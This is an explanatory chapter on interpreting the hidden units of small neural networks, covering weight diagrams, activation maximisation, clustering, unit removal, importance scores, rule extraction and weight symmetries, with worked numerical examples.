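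The hidden units turn out to be simple. The chapter's list of hidden activations for all 16 pairs of numbers shows that the remaining unit is on exactly when the sum is below 4, which is hard to see from the weights. A complete list is practical because the inputs are few and each has a clear meaning. The symmetry task has 64 strings, and modular addition with p = 23 has 529 pairs.

Handwritten digit recognition lacks most of these advantages, even when the network is about the same size. The addition network of He and colleagues has 512 × 46 = 23,552 weights, almost as many as the 23,860 adjustable numbers in the textbook's digit network with 30 hidden units. But four numbers (a frequency, a phase and two wave heights) are enough to reproduce all 46 weights of a unit in the addition network. The digit network has far fewer units, but each has 784 incoming weights, and no known formula reproduces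 them from a few numbers.

Nobody can write down a rule for what makes an image a 3 that is precise enough to look for in the weights. Nobody can list all the possible images either, and a single pixel means little by itself, whereas one input in the family-tree network stands for Colin. It's also unclear which images an explanation should cover, since most arrangements of 784 pixels don't look like digits.

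The digit network's weights determine its answer for every image, but a person can find that answer only by doing the full calculation. For modular addition, a person can replace the trained weights with Gromov's formula and still get the right answers, and for symmetry, a person can predict the answer by comparing three pairs of digits. An equally good explanation of a digit network would have to describe its hidden units much more briefly than the weights do and still predict which images the network will get wrong.

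## Drawing a hidden unit's weights and interpreting the picture

Most attempts to explain a digit network's hidden units start with a drawing of their weights. A drawing shows hundreds of weights at once, but the choice of layout, colour scale and form of the input affects what the unit seems to encode.

### Weights drawn as squares

Rumelhart and colleagues drew their family-tree weights as what people now call a Hinton diagram. According to *Hinton diagrams*, a help page for the plotting library Matplotlib, each weight is a square, white if the weight is positive and black if it is negative, with an area proportional to the weight's magnitude. In the symmetry network, weights of 14.2, 7.2 and 3.6 would have areas in a ratio of about 4:2:1, so the sides of the largest square would be only about twice as long as those of the smallest.

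R-universe's *Why Hinton Diagrams?*, the documentation for a similar drawing program, argues that people compare areas much better than shades of a colour. The middle of a coloured grid's colour range also has to be exactly at zero, or readers will misread the signs of small weights.

The weight diagram in *A learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) includes more than most later ones do. It gives each unit a box containing a small map of the whole network, with a square for every connection to that unit, so a hidden unit's box shows its weights on both sides. The box also shows the unit's bias, at the unit's own position on the map, which would otherwise be empty.

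The network had to signal which of four units was on, using only two hidden units, so each of the four got its own on-off combination. For one of them, both hidden units were off. That unit received no input from the hidden layer and needed a positive bias to come on, so a drawing of the weights alone would not have explained its behavior.

The layout can also make the weights easier to interpret. In the family-tree diagram, the 12 English people are in one row and the matching Italians are directly below them, so a unit that distinguishes the nationalities has one mostly white row and one mostly black row. This pattern would be much harder to see if the same 24 weights were in alphabetical order.

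That diagram was also easier to interpret than any drawing of a digit network because only one person input is on at a time, so a person's weight plus the bias is exactly the unit's weighted sum for that person. The 24 squares are in effect a complete list of what the unit does. The ink in an average MNIST image equals about 100 fully black pixels, so a reader has to add up a hundred or more weights by eye to guess a hidden unit's response to a single digit.

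### Colour scales and preprocessing

With 784 weights, squares become too small to compare, so people usually draw a hidden unit's incoming weights as a weight image, as they do with the templates of a single-layer network. The picture then depends on which weight values are shown as black and white.

Burger, Schuler and Harmeling (2012), in *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2*, trained networks to remove noise from photographs. One network took a noisy patch of 17 by 17 pixels, passed it through 2,047 tanh hidden units and produced a cleaned patch of the same size. They drew each unit's weights as an image with its own grey scale, and some of the images looked like static. The units in those images had nearly the same weight on every pixel. If a unit's weights range from 0.050 to 0.052, its own scale shows 0.050 as black and 0.052 as white, while a scale from −1 to 1 would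 show a plain grey square. Burger and colleagues interpret these units as measuring the average brightness of the patch.

Using one scale for all units avoids this but can cause other problems. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, an example from the programming library scikit-learn, sets the ends of its scale to half the smallest and half the largest incoming weight in the network. All weights beyond those ends appear as plain black or white. The middle of the scale is also usually not zero. If the weights ran from −1 to 0.6, the scale would run from −0.5 to 0.3 and mid-grey would stand for −0.1, so a weight of zero would look slightly positive.

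A change of scale leaves the weights alone. Preprocessing the input changes the weights themselves, even if the unit goes on computing the same thing. Suppose someone inverts the MNIST images, so that each pixel x becomes 1 − x. The unit can keep all its activations if its weights change sign and its bias grows by the sum of the old weights:

w·x + b = −w·(1 − x) + (b + Σ w_i)

Its weight image is now the photographic negative of the old one, although it responds to every digit exactly as before.

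Other kinds of preprocessing change the shapes in the picture. UFLDL's *Visualizing a Trained Autoencoder*, a page from a Stanford tutorial, shows weight images full of clean edges and mentions in a footnote that the training images were "whitened", which makes neighbouring pixels less correlated. A crude version with two pixels keeps x1 and replaces x2 with x2 − x1. A unit with weights of 1 and 1 on these new inputs computes x1 + (x2 − x1) = x2, so its weights on the original pixels are 0 and 1. Both sets of weights correctly describe the unit, but the first is drawn as an even block and the second as a single dot.

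### Do hidden units detect parts of digits?

The idea that each hidden unit might detect one part of a digit comes with a prediction about weight images. LibreTexts' *A simple network to classify handwritten digits* reprints the example of four hidden units that each detect a piece of a 0, which comes from Michael Nielsen's textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning. Such a unit can work "by heavily weighting input pixels which overlap with the image" of its piece and giving the other pixels little weight. Its weight image would show a curved stroke on a plain background. (In practice it would also need negative weights beside the stroke, or a large blob of ink would activate it just as strongly.)

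Nielsen uses the idea to explain why ten outputs work better than four outputs that encode the digit in binary. Pieces of a shape are natural evidence for a 0, but it is hard to see how they could be evidence about the first bit, which is 1 only for 8 and 9. The argument is a reasonable heuristic for designing a network.

3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, a lesson from a mathematics education site, examines a trained network with two hidden layers of 16 units. An earlier lesson had raised the hope that the first layer might detect short edges and the second might combine them into loops and lines. The network classified about 96 per cent of new images correctly, but the weight images of its first hidden layer looked "almost random", with some loose, blobby patterns and no isolated edges.

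The lesson's conclusion that the network doesn't really pick up general patterns seems too strong, since the network does well on handwriting it has never seen. The lesson also points out that the network confidently classifies an image of random noise as a 5, but a network made of perfect stroke detectors might do the same. If each pixel is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, such an image has nearly four times as much ink as an average digit, and some of it falls on border pixels whose weights are still random. Nothing in the training encouraged uncertain outputs either, as 3Blue1Brown acknowledges.

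Sixteen units are also too few to detect every short edge at every position. In a network this small, a unit that responds to a mixture of regions is probably more useful than one that responds only to a particular edge.

The scikit-learn example has one hidden layer of 40 units and draws the weights of 16 of them. The program trains on 21,000 images for only eight passes and classifies 95.3 per cent of the other 49,000 correctly. According to scikit-learn, longer training would make the weights look much smoother, so some of the graininess in these pictures is left over from the random starting weights. The border would stay speckled, but the speckles would look fainter if the other weights grew and widened the shared scale.

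scikit-learn suggests using such pictures to check the training. Weights without structure may mean that the network never used them, and very large ones may mean that the learning rate was too high or the regularisation too weak. Neither example counts how many units resemble a stroke. Together they are good evidence that a network can read digits well without an obvious set of part detectors, but a few units could still be detecting parts.

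### Networks that reproduce images

Clear strokes and edges are much more common in the hidden units of networks that have to produce an image. Hinton's University of Toronto lecture slide, *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units*, shows units from a network that models handwritten 2s. Each unit connects to every pixel, but most have learned local features, and adding some of these together reproduces any 2 very accurately. The sparse autoencoder on UFLDL's page, a network that reproduces its input while keeping most hidden units inactive, has 100 units that detect edges at different positions and angles. Most of the 2,047 units in Burger and colleagues' network look like either a small dot or a Gabor filter, a patch of light and dark stripes that fades at the sides.

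The output of such a network is also an image, so each hidden unit has one outgoing weight per output pixel, and these can form a second picture. If v_j is the outgoing picture of unit j and h_j is its activation, then

output image = Σ_j h_j v_j + c

Every pixel with the wrong amount of ink counts as an error. Suppose that 2s had ten kinds of top and ten kinds of base, in any combination. Covering all 100 combinations would take 100 units if each drew a complete 2, but only 20 if each drew a top or a base.

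A digit classifier has no such reason to prefer local parts, because its training error depends only on its ten output scores. If ink in one corner and no ink in another helps tell 4s from 9s, a single unit can usefully combine the two, even though the combination isn't a recognizable part of a digit.

The nonlinear f and the pressure to keep most units inactive must contribute to the clean edges in UFLDL's picture, as well as the task. If f were linear, one could blend the hidden units' pictures, adjust the weights on the other side to compensate, and get the same output image, so local pictures would have no advantage.

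In Burger and colleagues' network with one hidden layer, each unit's outgoing picture looks like its incoming one apart from overall scale, although nothing in the training required this. A unit that detects a certain edge adds a similar edge to the output. The two pictures can differ, though, depending on the noise, which changed the incoming weights more than the outgoing ones. The incoming weights often had stripes when the noise was horizontal stripes, and often followed long edges when it was random black and white specks.

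This is another example of the difference between a filter and a pattern. The incoming weights have to cancel the noise as well as detect the edge, while the outgoing weights only have to draw the edge. So for a network that produces images, the picture of a unit's outgoing weights is probably the better guide to what the unit represents.

### From the picture to a meaning

Someone who sees a stroke in a weight image and concludes that the unit detects this stroke is relying on four premises:

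1. Among inputs of a given size, the one that looks like the weight image activates the unit most.
2. Real inputs resemble the weight image.
3. The unit is active on those inputs and not on others.
4. Later weights use the unit's activity.

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) and UFLDL both state the first premise for units connected directly to the pixels. "Size" here means the length |x|, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The weighted sum w·x equals |w| |x| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights and the image, so for a fixed length it is largest when the two point in the same direction. For length 1, the image that maximizes the sum is x = w / |w|.

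That image has negative pixels wherever the weights are negative, and real images don't. Other limits on the image give other answers. Here are the best images for a unit with only four pixels:

| Limit on the image | Weight 4 | Weight 3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of 1, any pixel values | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.09 | −0.37 |
| Pixels from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pixels from 0 to 1, adding up to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

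Only the top row looks like the weight image. In the middle row, the pixel with a weight of 0.5 gets as much ink as the pixel with a weight of 4.

A picture of a hidden unit's weights can show light and dark blobs surrounded by static, unlike a real digit. A unit in the first hidden layer responds to only one direction in the space of images, so a 784-pixel image can change in 783 independent directions without changing the unit's weighted sum. Two digits that look nothing alike can therefore activate the unit equally.

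Faint weights make it hard to tell from the picture which inputs give a hidden unit a large weighted sum. For example, a weight image might have a bright stroke of 10 pixels, each with a weight of 1, and 200 other pixels with weights of 0.15. On a scale from −1 to 1, those 200 pixels look almost the same as zero. But a digit that misses the stroke and puts 100 pixels' worth of ink on the faint area gets a weighted sum of 15, compared with 10 for a digit that fills only the stroke.

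The picture doesn't show the bias or f, which also affect when the unit is active. Suppose the same unit used ReLU and had no weights other than its stroke. With a bias of −12, it would never be active, and with a bias of 12, it would be active even for a blank image.

In Burger and colleagues' denoising network, nearly all activations were close to −1 or 1. Units whose average was near zero were at 1 for about half of the patches and at −1 for the rest. These units added either the picture of their outgoing weights or its negative at full strength to almost every patch, even though a picture of an edge suggests a unit that is inactive until the edge appears. Other units had almost the same activation on nearly every patch, although their weight images showed fine, clear stripes.

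Checking whether a hidden unit affects the classification requires its outgoing weights. For a digit classifier, one can subtract the average of the ten outgoing weights from each of them and draw the results as a row of squares beside the weight image. If the results are all close to zero, the unit has little effect on the classification, however clear its weight image is.

Burger and colleagues also examined which units were useful in their best network, which had four hidden layers and 3,072 units in the first. They repeatedly ran it with only 1,500 of those units' weight images intact. The images associated with good results tended to show clear, large-scale features, while those associated with poor results looked noisier, so a clear picture was some evidence that a unit in this network was useful. Across networks, however, noisier images accompanied better performance. Adding a second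 hidden layer made the first layer's weight images noisier, and using four layers made them noisier still, yet each of these networks removed noise better than the one before.

3Blue1Brown suggests drawing a 3, slowly extending it into an 8, and watching which hidden units change as the network's answer changes. A person can then look at those units' weight images to work out which pixels made the difference.

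### Units in deeper layers

A unit in a second hidden layer has weights on the first layer's activations instead of on pixels, so its weights have no natural arrangement as a picture. *Visualizing Weights*, an article about larger image networks, notes that researchers often show first-layer weights but seldom look at those of other layers.

One way to draw a deeper unit is to add up the first layer's weight images, each multiplied by its weight to that unit. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues warn that reading deeper weights can mislead because of the nonlinear functions between layers. The XOR network is an extreme case. Both hidden units have incoming weights of (1, 1), and their outgoing weights are 1 and −1. The sum is (1, 1) − (1, 1) = (0, 0), so the picture is blank even though the output depends on both inputs. Erhan and colleagues add that people usually include only the strongest connections,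 with no clear rule for how many to keep.

Their alternative, activation maximisation, goes back to the first premise and searches for the best image directly:

x* = the image x with |x| = ρ that gives the unit its largest weighted sum

The search resembles gradient descent, except that it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. It starts from random pixels, changes each one slightly in the direction that raises the unit's sum, rescales the image to a fixed length ρ, the average length of the images in the dataset, and repeats until the sum stops growing. For a unit in the first layer, this produces the weight image again.

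Erhan and colleagues tried the method on networks with three hidden layers, trained without labels on either digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. They used nine random starts for each unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same image. For digits, some third-layer images looked like "pseudo-digits". They also fed each image to all the other units, and it mostly activated the unit it was made for. One network trained on photographs had first-layer weights that looked so poor that the researchers might have dismissed the network as a bad model, but its second-layer images contained clear edges and gratings.

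The method stopped working well when the researchers enlarged the patches to 20 by 20 pixels. The search no longer settled on a single image, and they suspected it had worked before only because the data were simple. They had also tried keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 for digits, which gave worse pictures.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) says that earlier images were less recognizable and adds several forms of regularisation to the search, which here means a preference for some images over others. The resulting images are easier to interpret, but they are no longer simply the ones that activate the unit most, and some of their clarity comes from the added preferences.

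Even a correct best image gives little information about how a unit responds to other images. Stanford University's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* therefore shows the best image together with changes to it that barely affect the unit's activation. One hidden unit's activation stayed about the same when its best image, a striped patch, was moved, rotated or resized, but changed sharply when the two edges of a stripe were no longer parallel.

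Another check is to find the real inputs that activate the unit most. Burger and colleagues did this for the deeper layers of their best network, searching 6,768 photographs with many thousands of patches each. Some of the patches they found resembled the image produced by activation maximisation, but in many cases the resemblance was unclear. In the third hidden layer, many of the images from activation maximisation looked like random pixels.

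## Testing what a hidden unit does

Running the network gives much better evidence than a weight image about which real inputs activate a hidden unit and whether the network depends on it. A person can record the unit's activation on many inputs, alter the inputs to see how the activation changes, or remove the unit and count the network's errors.

### Grouping inputs by their activations

*Learning and Representation in Connectionist Models* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1988) describes NETtalk, a network that turns English spelling into speech sounds. Its input is a window of seven letters, and its 26 outputs describe the sound and stress of the middle letter. When trained on the 1,000 most common English words, a network with no hidden units levelled off at 82 per cent of sounds correct on those words, while one with 120 hidden units reached 98 per cent. On a dictionary of 20,012 words, the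 network with 120 hidden units started at 77 per cent.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined a version of NETtalk with 80 hidden units, about a fifth of which were highly active for any given input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most contributed to several regularities, so labeling single units was of limited use. Instead, they treated the 80 activations as a point in 80-dimensional space. For each of 79 letter-to-sound pairs, such as "c" pronounced as k, they averaged the activations over all its occurrences in the training words. A clustering program then arranged the 79 average points in a tree by repeatedly merging the closest points or groups.

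The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Pairs with the same letter tended to be close together among the vowels, as did pairs with similar sounds among the consonants. Three networks with different random starts had completely different weights but nearly the same tree. Comparing their weight images would not have revealed this similarity.

Some of this structure could come from the input. English vowels usually have consonants on either side, so the letters around a vowel differ on average from those around a consonant, and even untrained hidden units would respond to that difference. The grouping of consonants by sound is harder to explain this way, because the input contains only letters. Clustering the activations of an untrained network would show how much of the structure training added.

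Gorman and Sejnowski also used clustering in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*. They multiplied a hidden unit's 60 incoming weights by the 60 values of each echo and grouped the echoes by these products, which show how much each value contributed to the unit's input. They concluded that the hidden units responded to an echo's bandwidth and to how it began and faded. The sonar pulse rises in pitch, so the frequency bands also carry information about time. These are sensible features to detect, but the echoes are linearly separable, so the task doesn't require units that detect them.

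Clustering can also misplace inputs that the network handles correctly. Bullinaria studied a similar reading network in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*. It had 300 hidden units and pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly. A cluster tree of 72 words containing "i" mostly separated the long vowel from the short one, but it grouped "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", although the network gave all four the right vowel.

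Clustering by distance can mislead because distance counts every hidden unit equally, while the output weights give some units more influence than others. Suppose an output has a weight of 10 on one hidden unit, 0 on another, and a bias of −5. Three words have hidden activations of (0.4, 0), (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1). The output sums are −1, 1 and 1, so the last two words get the same answer. Clustering would instead join the first two, which are only 0.2 apart.

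Bullinaria's remedy is to plot the weighted sums that the output units compute. These plots always agree with the network's answers. In them, the exception words were on the correct side of the border but close to it.

### Changing one feature of the input

Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, trained small networks called ALVINN to steer a van. The input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and the 30 outputs stood for directions from sharp left to sharp right. One hidden unit had positive weights in a road-shaped area on the left of the image, and its outgoing weights favoured a sharp left turn. It also had some positive weights on the right, so a road slightly right of centre would excite it a little, and it weakly favoured a slight right turn. The obvious label, "road on the left", would therefore be incomplete. Another unit responded to roads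 on both sides of the centre and favoured both matching turns.

Sensitivity analysis measures such responses directly. The experimenter changes one input feature, such as the position of the road, in steps and records the unit's activation and its effect on the outputs. *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis* (Pomerleau and Touretzky, 1993) covers the method. For the unit that responds to two road positions, a graph of activation against position should have two peaks.

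That unit can't determine the turn by itself. For example, it might add 2 to the scores for both a slight left and a slight right turn, while another unit adds 1 to the score for a slight right turn when the road is right of centre. The right turn then scores 3 and the left turn 2. A graph for either unit alone wouldn't show how their combined contributions determine the turn. Pomerleau analyzed whole networks as well as single units.

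A graph of a hidden unit's response covers only the feature that the tester chose to vary. When Pomerleau trained ALVINN on highways, it developed detectors for painted lane markers instead of road-shaped areas. Testing a lane-marker unit on images of unmarked roads could make it seem to do nothing.

### Bands of activation

Another approach is to start from the recorded activations and search for features that explain them. Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes a 1995 example by Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues. Their network had 14 inputs, ten hidden units and three outputs, and it judged 576 short arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B". They ran all the arguments through the trained network and plotted each hidden unit's 576 activations along a line, where the dots often formed separate bands.

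For each band they listed the "definite features". A definite feature is either an input with the same value for every argument in the band, or a pair of inputs that always agree or always differ. Hidden unit 8 gave the cleanest result:

| Band | Arguments | Mean activation | Definite feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | the connective is "or" |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | the connective is "if ... then" |
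| C | 192 | 0.82 | the connective is "not both ... and" |

The three bands contain all 576 arguments, so this unit's activation is enough to identify the connective. Most units were messier. Unit 3, for example, had a band of 456 arguments near zero with no definite features.

The method relies on an unusual kind of hidden unit with a bell-shaped f, for example

f(z) = e^(−πz²)

A bell-shaped unit's activation is 1 only when the weighted sum plus bias is exactly 0, meaning the positive and negative terms balance, and it falls towards 0 on either side. With weights of 1 and −1 and no bias, the activation is 1 when two binary inputs match and 0.04 when they differ, so the unit detects whether the inputs agree. A sigmoid unit is on whenever its sum is high enough, which many unrelated combinations of inputs can produce. Sigmoid or ReLU units may also have no gaps between their activations, in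 which case there are no bands to interpret.

Small bands also produce definite features by chance. If a band held four arguments and the 14 inputs were coin flips, each input would have a one in eight chance of being constant across the band. On average, about two inputs would be constant, and about 11 of the 91 pairs would always agree or always differ. Bands of 192 arguments don't have this problem. But the bands for "or" and "if ... then" are only 0.08 apart in activation, and whether that difference affects the outputs depends on the outgoing weights.

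### Removing a unit

Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, define the relevance of a unit by what happens without it:

relevance = error without the unit − error with the unit

Large outgoing weights are not enough to show that a hidden unit is important. Their effects may cancel out in later layers, or the units they feed into may already be saturated. The hidden unit's activation may also be nearly constant, in which case a bias could replace the unit.

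Measuring relevance directly takes a full pass through the training examples for every unit. To save time, Mozer and Smolensky imagine multiplying a unit's activation by a number α, which is 1 normally and 0 when the unit is gone. If E is the error, then relevance is E(α = 0) − E(α = 1). If E followed a straight line between these two values, the difference would equal

−dE/dα, measured at α = 1

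Backpropagation can compute this slope for all the units together, so there is no need to remove any of them.

In one test, the output should be on if inputs A and B are both on (the rule), or if all four inputs A to D are off (the exception). One of the two hidden units learned the rule and the other learned the exception. Over 100 training runs, the estimated relevance averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. Removing the exception unit leaves a simple network that is wrong on one of the 16 possible input patterns.

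These estimates measured error as |t − y|, the absolute difference between target and output. With squared error, the exception unit scored slightly higher, 0.033 to 0.029. The slope of (t − y)² contains the factor t − y, which is close to zero when the output is almost right, however much the output depends on the unit. The network always learned the exception last, so the exception had the largest remaining error and dominated the squared-error estimate.

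Duplicate units cause trouble even for the direct measurement. Suppose that two hidden units both copy an input x, which is 0 or 1, and that the output should equal x:

output = sigmoid(10·h1 + 10·h2 − 5)

For x = 1, removing units has these effects:

| Units kept | Sum at the output | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 15 | 0.9999997 | 0.0000003 |
| Either one | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Neither | −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

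Each unit has a relevance of 0.007, although the network fails when both are removed. For x = 0 both units are off, so removing them changes nothing. The slope gives a lower estimate, about 0.000003, because the sigmoid is almost flat at 15. The slope estimate would also be far too low for a single unit with an outgoing weight of 20, which the network couldn't do without. Mozer and Smolensky reduce this problem by stopping training once the outputs are within a margin of their targets, and they use the estimates only to rank units.

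Duplicate units do little harm when trimming a network. Mozer and Smolensky remove one unit at a time, retrain and measure again, so after one copy is removed, the remaining copy has a high relevance. But duplicates are a serious problem for explaining a network, because a relevance near zero can mean either that a unit does nothing or that another unit does the same thing.

Wide networks have a lot of this redundancy. Bullinaria compared each hidden unit's contribution to an output, its activation times its outgoing weight, with the output's total sum. If the contribution is larger than the total and has the same sign, removing it reverses the answer. In one simple model, every input pattern depended on at least one such contribution when the hidden layer was the smallest that worked, but none did when it had more than 150 units. Removing units one at a time from a network that wide could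 make every unit look useless.

Trimming can produce a small network that would be hard to train from scratch. In one task, two inputs select which of four other inputs the output should copy. Networks with four hidden units failed to learn this in 17 per cent of runs, whereas networks that started with eight and were trimmed to four never failed. Trimming might also help with the binary addition task, where a spare hidden unit made training reliable but made the units harder to interpret.

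The effect of removing a unit also depends on what value replaces its activation. If a tanh unit is always near −1 and has an outgoing weight of 3, setting its activation to 0 raises the output sum by about 3 and may cause many errors. Setting it to its average leaves the output almost unchanged, which better reflects that the unit does not respond to the input.

### Importance scores from products of weights

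Some popular scores skip the experiment and use only the weights. They rank inputs instead of hidden units, by adding up the paths from an input through the hidden layer to the output. For a network with one output, the formula that G. David Garson published in 1991 is

importance of input i ∝ Σ_j |v_j| × |W_ji| / Σ_k |W_jk|

Here v_j and W_ji are hidden unit j's outgoing and incoming weights. The formula divides the size of each outgoing weight among the inputs in proportion to the sizes of the incoming weights, and ignores all signs. Julian Olden and colleagues later proposed keeping the signs:

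importance of input i = Σ_j v_j × W_ji

The two can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Consider two ReLU units without biases. One has incoming weights of 4 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, while the other has incoming weights of 4 and −1 and an outgoing weight of −1. Garson's formula gives x1 an importance of 80 per cent and x2 20 per cent. The signed version gives x1 a score of 4 − 4 = 0 and x2 a score of 1 + 1 = 2. Running the network shows what the inputs really do:

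| x1 | x2 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Switching x2 on raises the output by 1 or 2, and switching x1 on raises it by 0 or 1, so Garson's ranking is backwards. The signed ranking puts the inputs in the correct order, but it shouldn't give x1 a score of zero, because switching x1 on doubles the output whenever x2 is on.

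In 2004 Olden, Joy and Death compared nine scoring methods on simulated data, for which they knew the true importance of every input. The signed-product score recovered the true ranking best and Garson's formula did worst. This is a good reason to avoid Garson's formula, but the signed-product score can also fail. In the XOR network with OR and AND units, it is zero for both inputs, while Garson's formula correctly assigns each input half the importance.

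Both scores can also mislead when nothing cancels. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with four inputs of −1 or 1 and a single hidden unit, on examples where input A alone determined the answer and B and C were only correlated with it. The average weights from A, B, C and the fourth input were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. Garson's formula would give A about 60 per cent of the importance and B 24 per cent. But removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing any other input barely changed it. A's weight is larger than the other three combined, so A always determines the sign of the weighted sum.

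### Replacing the network with rules

Rule extraction looks for if-then rules that give the same answers as the network. Sebastian Thrun's method from the mid-1990s, validity interval analysis, can prove that a rule holds for every input it covers. It gives each input a range of allowed values and works out the range of each hidden activation and then of the output. It also works backwards, assuming that the rule's conclusion is false and narrowing the ranges. The proof succeeds if no possible values are left.

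In the mirror-symmetry network of Rumelhart and colleagues, bounds on the activations can prove the rule "if the first digit is 1 and the last is 0, the answer is 'not symmetric'". If the other four digits can take any value from 0 to 1, unit A's sum, including its bias of −1.1, is between 2.3 and 23.9, so its activation is at least 0.909. Unit B can only lower the output further. The output unit's sum is therefore at most 6.4 − 8.8 × 0.909 = −1.6, and the output is at most 0.17. This proves the rule for all 16 strings it covers without running any of them.

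The same calculation fails for the third and fourth digits. If they are 1 and 0, unit A's sum can be positive or negative depending on the outer digits, and the output's range includes both answers. The rule is true for strings of 0s and 1s but false for some values in between. For example, with a first digit of 0 and a last digit of 0.5, both units' sums are close to zero before the bias is added, and the network outputs "symmetric". Proving the rule requires splitting it into four cases, one for each combination of outer digits.

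The method may fail to prove a rule that is true of every allowed input, because each unit has its own range and the ranges don't record which activations occur together.

People judge extracted rules by their fidelity, the share of inputs on which they agree with the network, and by their length. Here is the trade for the symmetry network:

| Rule | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Always answer "not symmetric" | 56 of 64 |
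| "Not symmetric" if the outer pair differs, otherwise "symmetric" | 40 of 64 |
| The same, checking the two outermost pairs | 56 of 64 |
| The same, checking all three pairs | 64 of 64 |

The shortest rule explains nothing, yet it agrees with the network as often as the rule that checks two pairs.

The length of a hidden unit's description depends on the kinds of rules allowed. For example, one sentence can describe a unit that is on when at least 50 of 100 particular pixels are black. But if every rule has to take the form "if these pixels are black, the unit is on", the description needs about 10^29 rules, one for each set of 50 pixels.

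### Evidence that a unit encodes something

Unit A in the symmetry network is on for all 16 strings that start with 1 and end with 0, but it is also on for 12 other strings. Someone who thought the unit encoded "1 at the start and 0 at the end" and checked only those 16 strings would find perfect agreement and miss the other 12.

New inputs are a harder test of a label, especially if it predicts that the network will make a mistake. In Berkeley's logic network, all valid arguments of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" put the ten hidden units in the same combination of bands. The definite features of those bands nearly matched the textbook rule. They lacked only the condition that B and the conclusion must both be negated or both be unnegated, which the network never had to check on its restricted training set. One could test this account by giving the network the argument "If A then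 B; A; therefore not B", which it should accept as valid if the account is right.

A label should also do better than chance, and chance performance can be high. Bullinaria looked for a weighted sum of hidden activations that separated long from short "i" sounds. With 300 hidden units and 160 examples, the separation was perfect, but it was also perfect after Bullinaria assigned the examples to two groups at random. Cover's formula predicts this, because there were more adjustable weights than examples.

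With 30 hidden units, Bullinaria could no longer separate random groups, and the direction that separated the vowels was 3 degrees from the one the output weights used. In the network with 300 hidden units, the angle was 63 degrees. So a direction can separate two groups very well and have little to do with how the network tells them apart.

A correlation between a single unit and a label also needs a baseline. If someone checks 30 hidden units against 20 possible labels on 100 images, the strongest of the 600 correlations would probably be about 0.3 even if no unit had anything to do with any label. Random directions in the same hidden layer can serve as the baseline if the person checks 30 of them against the same labels and images.

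Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish several claims that researchers often treat as the same. A network doesn't necessarily use the information that researchers can read from its activations. Language models, for example, can encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. To show that a network uses the information, researchers can remove or change it and see whether later activations and answers change as expected.

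Even then, the experiment may show only that a unit matters, which Hu and colleagues distinguish from showing what it does. Removing unit A from the symmetry network makes it classify 28 asymmetric strings as symmetric. That fits the label "1 at the start and 0 at the end" reasonably well, because 16 of the 28 have this feature. The total number of errors doesn't distinguish this label from the full explanation, in which unit A weighs the differences within three mirror pairs, but the string 001000 does. Its outer digits match, so the label implies that unit A is off and that removing it is harmless. Unit A is actually on, and without it the network gives the wrong answer.

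The timing of the measurement can also change the result. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which silencing a brain region immediately disrupted singing, but the birds recovered after permanent damage to the same region. Mozer and Smolensky noticed that their networks also recovered easily after losing a unit. Testing immediately after removing a unit shows how much the current network depends on it, while testing after retraining shows whether the remaining units can learn to compensate for its loss.

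Hu and colleagues would also treat the choice of a single unit as a hypothesis. In one study they cite, researchers excluded the brain cells that were individually selective for a task and could still read information about the task from the remaining population. A similar experiment on a digit network would leave out the unit labeled "loop" and test whether the other units' activations can still be used to identify which new digits have loops. If they can, the label may be accurate, but the network also represents loops outside that unit.

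## Why different weights can compute the same function

Many different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function, so a network's outputs don't determine its weights. This makes hidden units harder to explain. Some differences between the sets are trivial, such as the order in which a program numbers the hidden units. Others mean that two networks solve the same task in different ways.

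### Swaps, sign flips and rescaling

Take a network with two inputs, two tanh hidden units and one output with no bias. The table gives each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, and the result for the input (1, 1):

| Version | Unit 1 (in; bias; out) | Unit 2 (in; bias; out) | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1; 1; 3 | 1, 1; −1.5; −2 | 0.964, 0.462 | 1.97 |
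| Units swapped | 1, 1; −1.5; −2 | 2, −1; 1; 3 | 0.462, 0.964 | 1.97 |
| Unit 1 flipped | −2, 1; −1; −3 | 1, 1; −1.5; −2 | −0.964, 0.462 | 1.97 |

Swapping hidden units doesn't change the output as long as each unit's outgoing weights move with its incoming ones, because the output is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter.

The sign flip works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). When unit 1's incoming weights and bias change sign, its activation does too, and the new outgoing weight of −3 cancels the change. The unit's weight image becomes its negative. The same flip works for a sigmoid unit if the output bias also increases by the old outgoing weight, because sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z).

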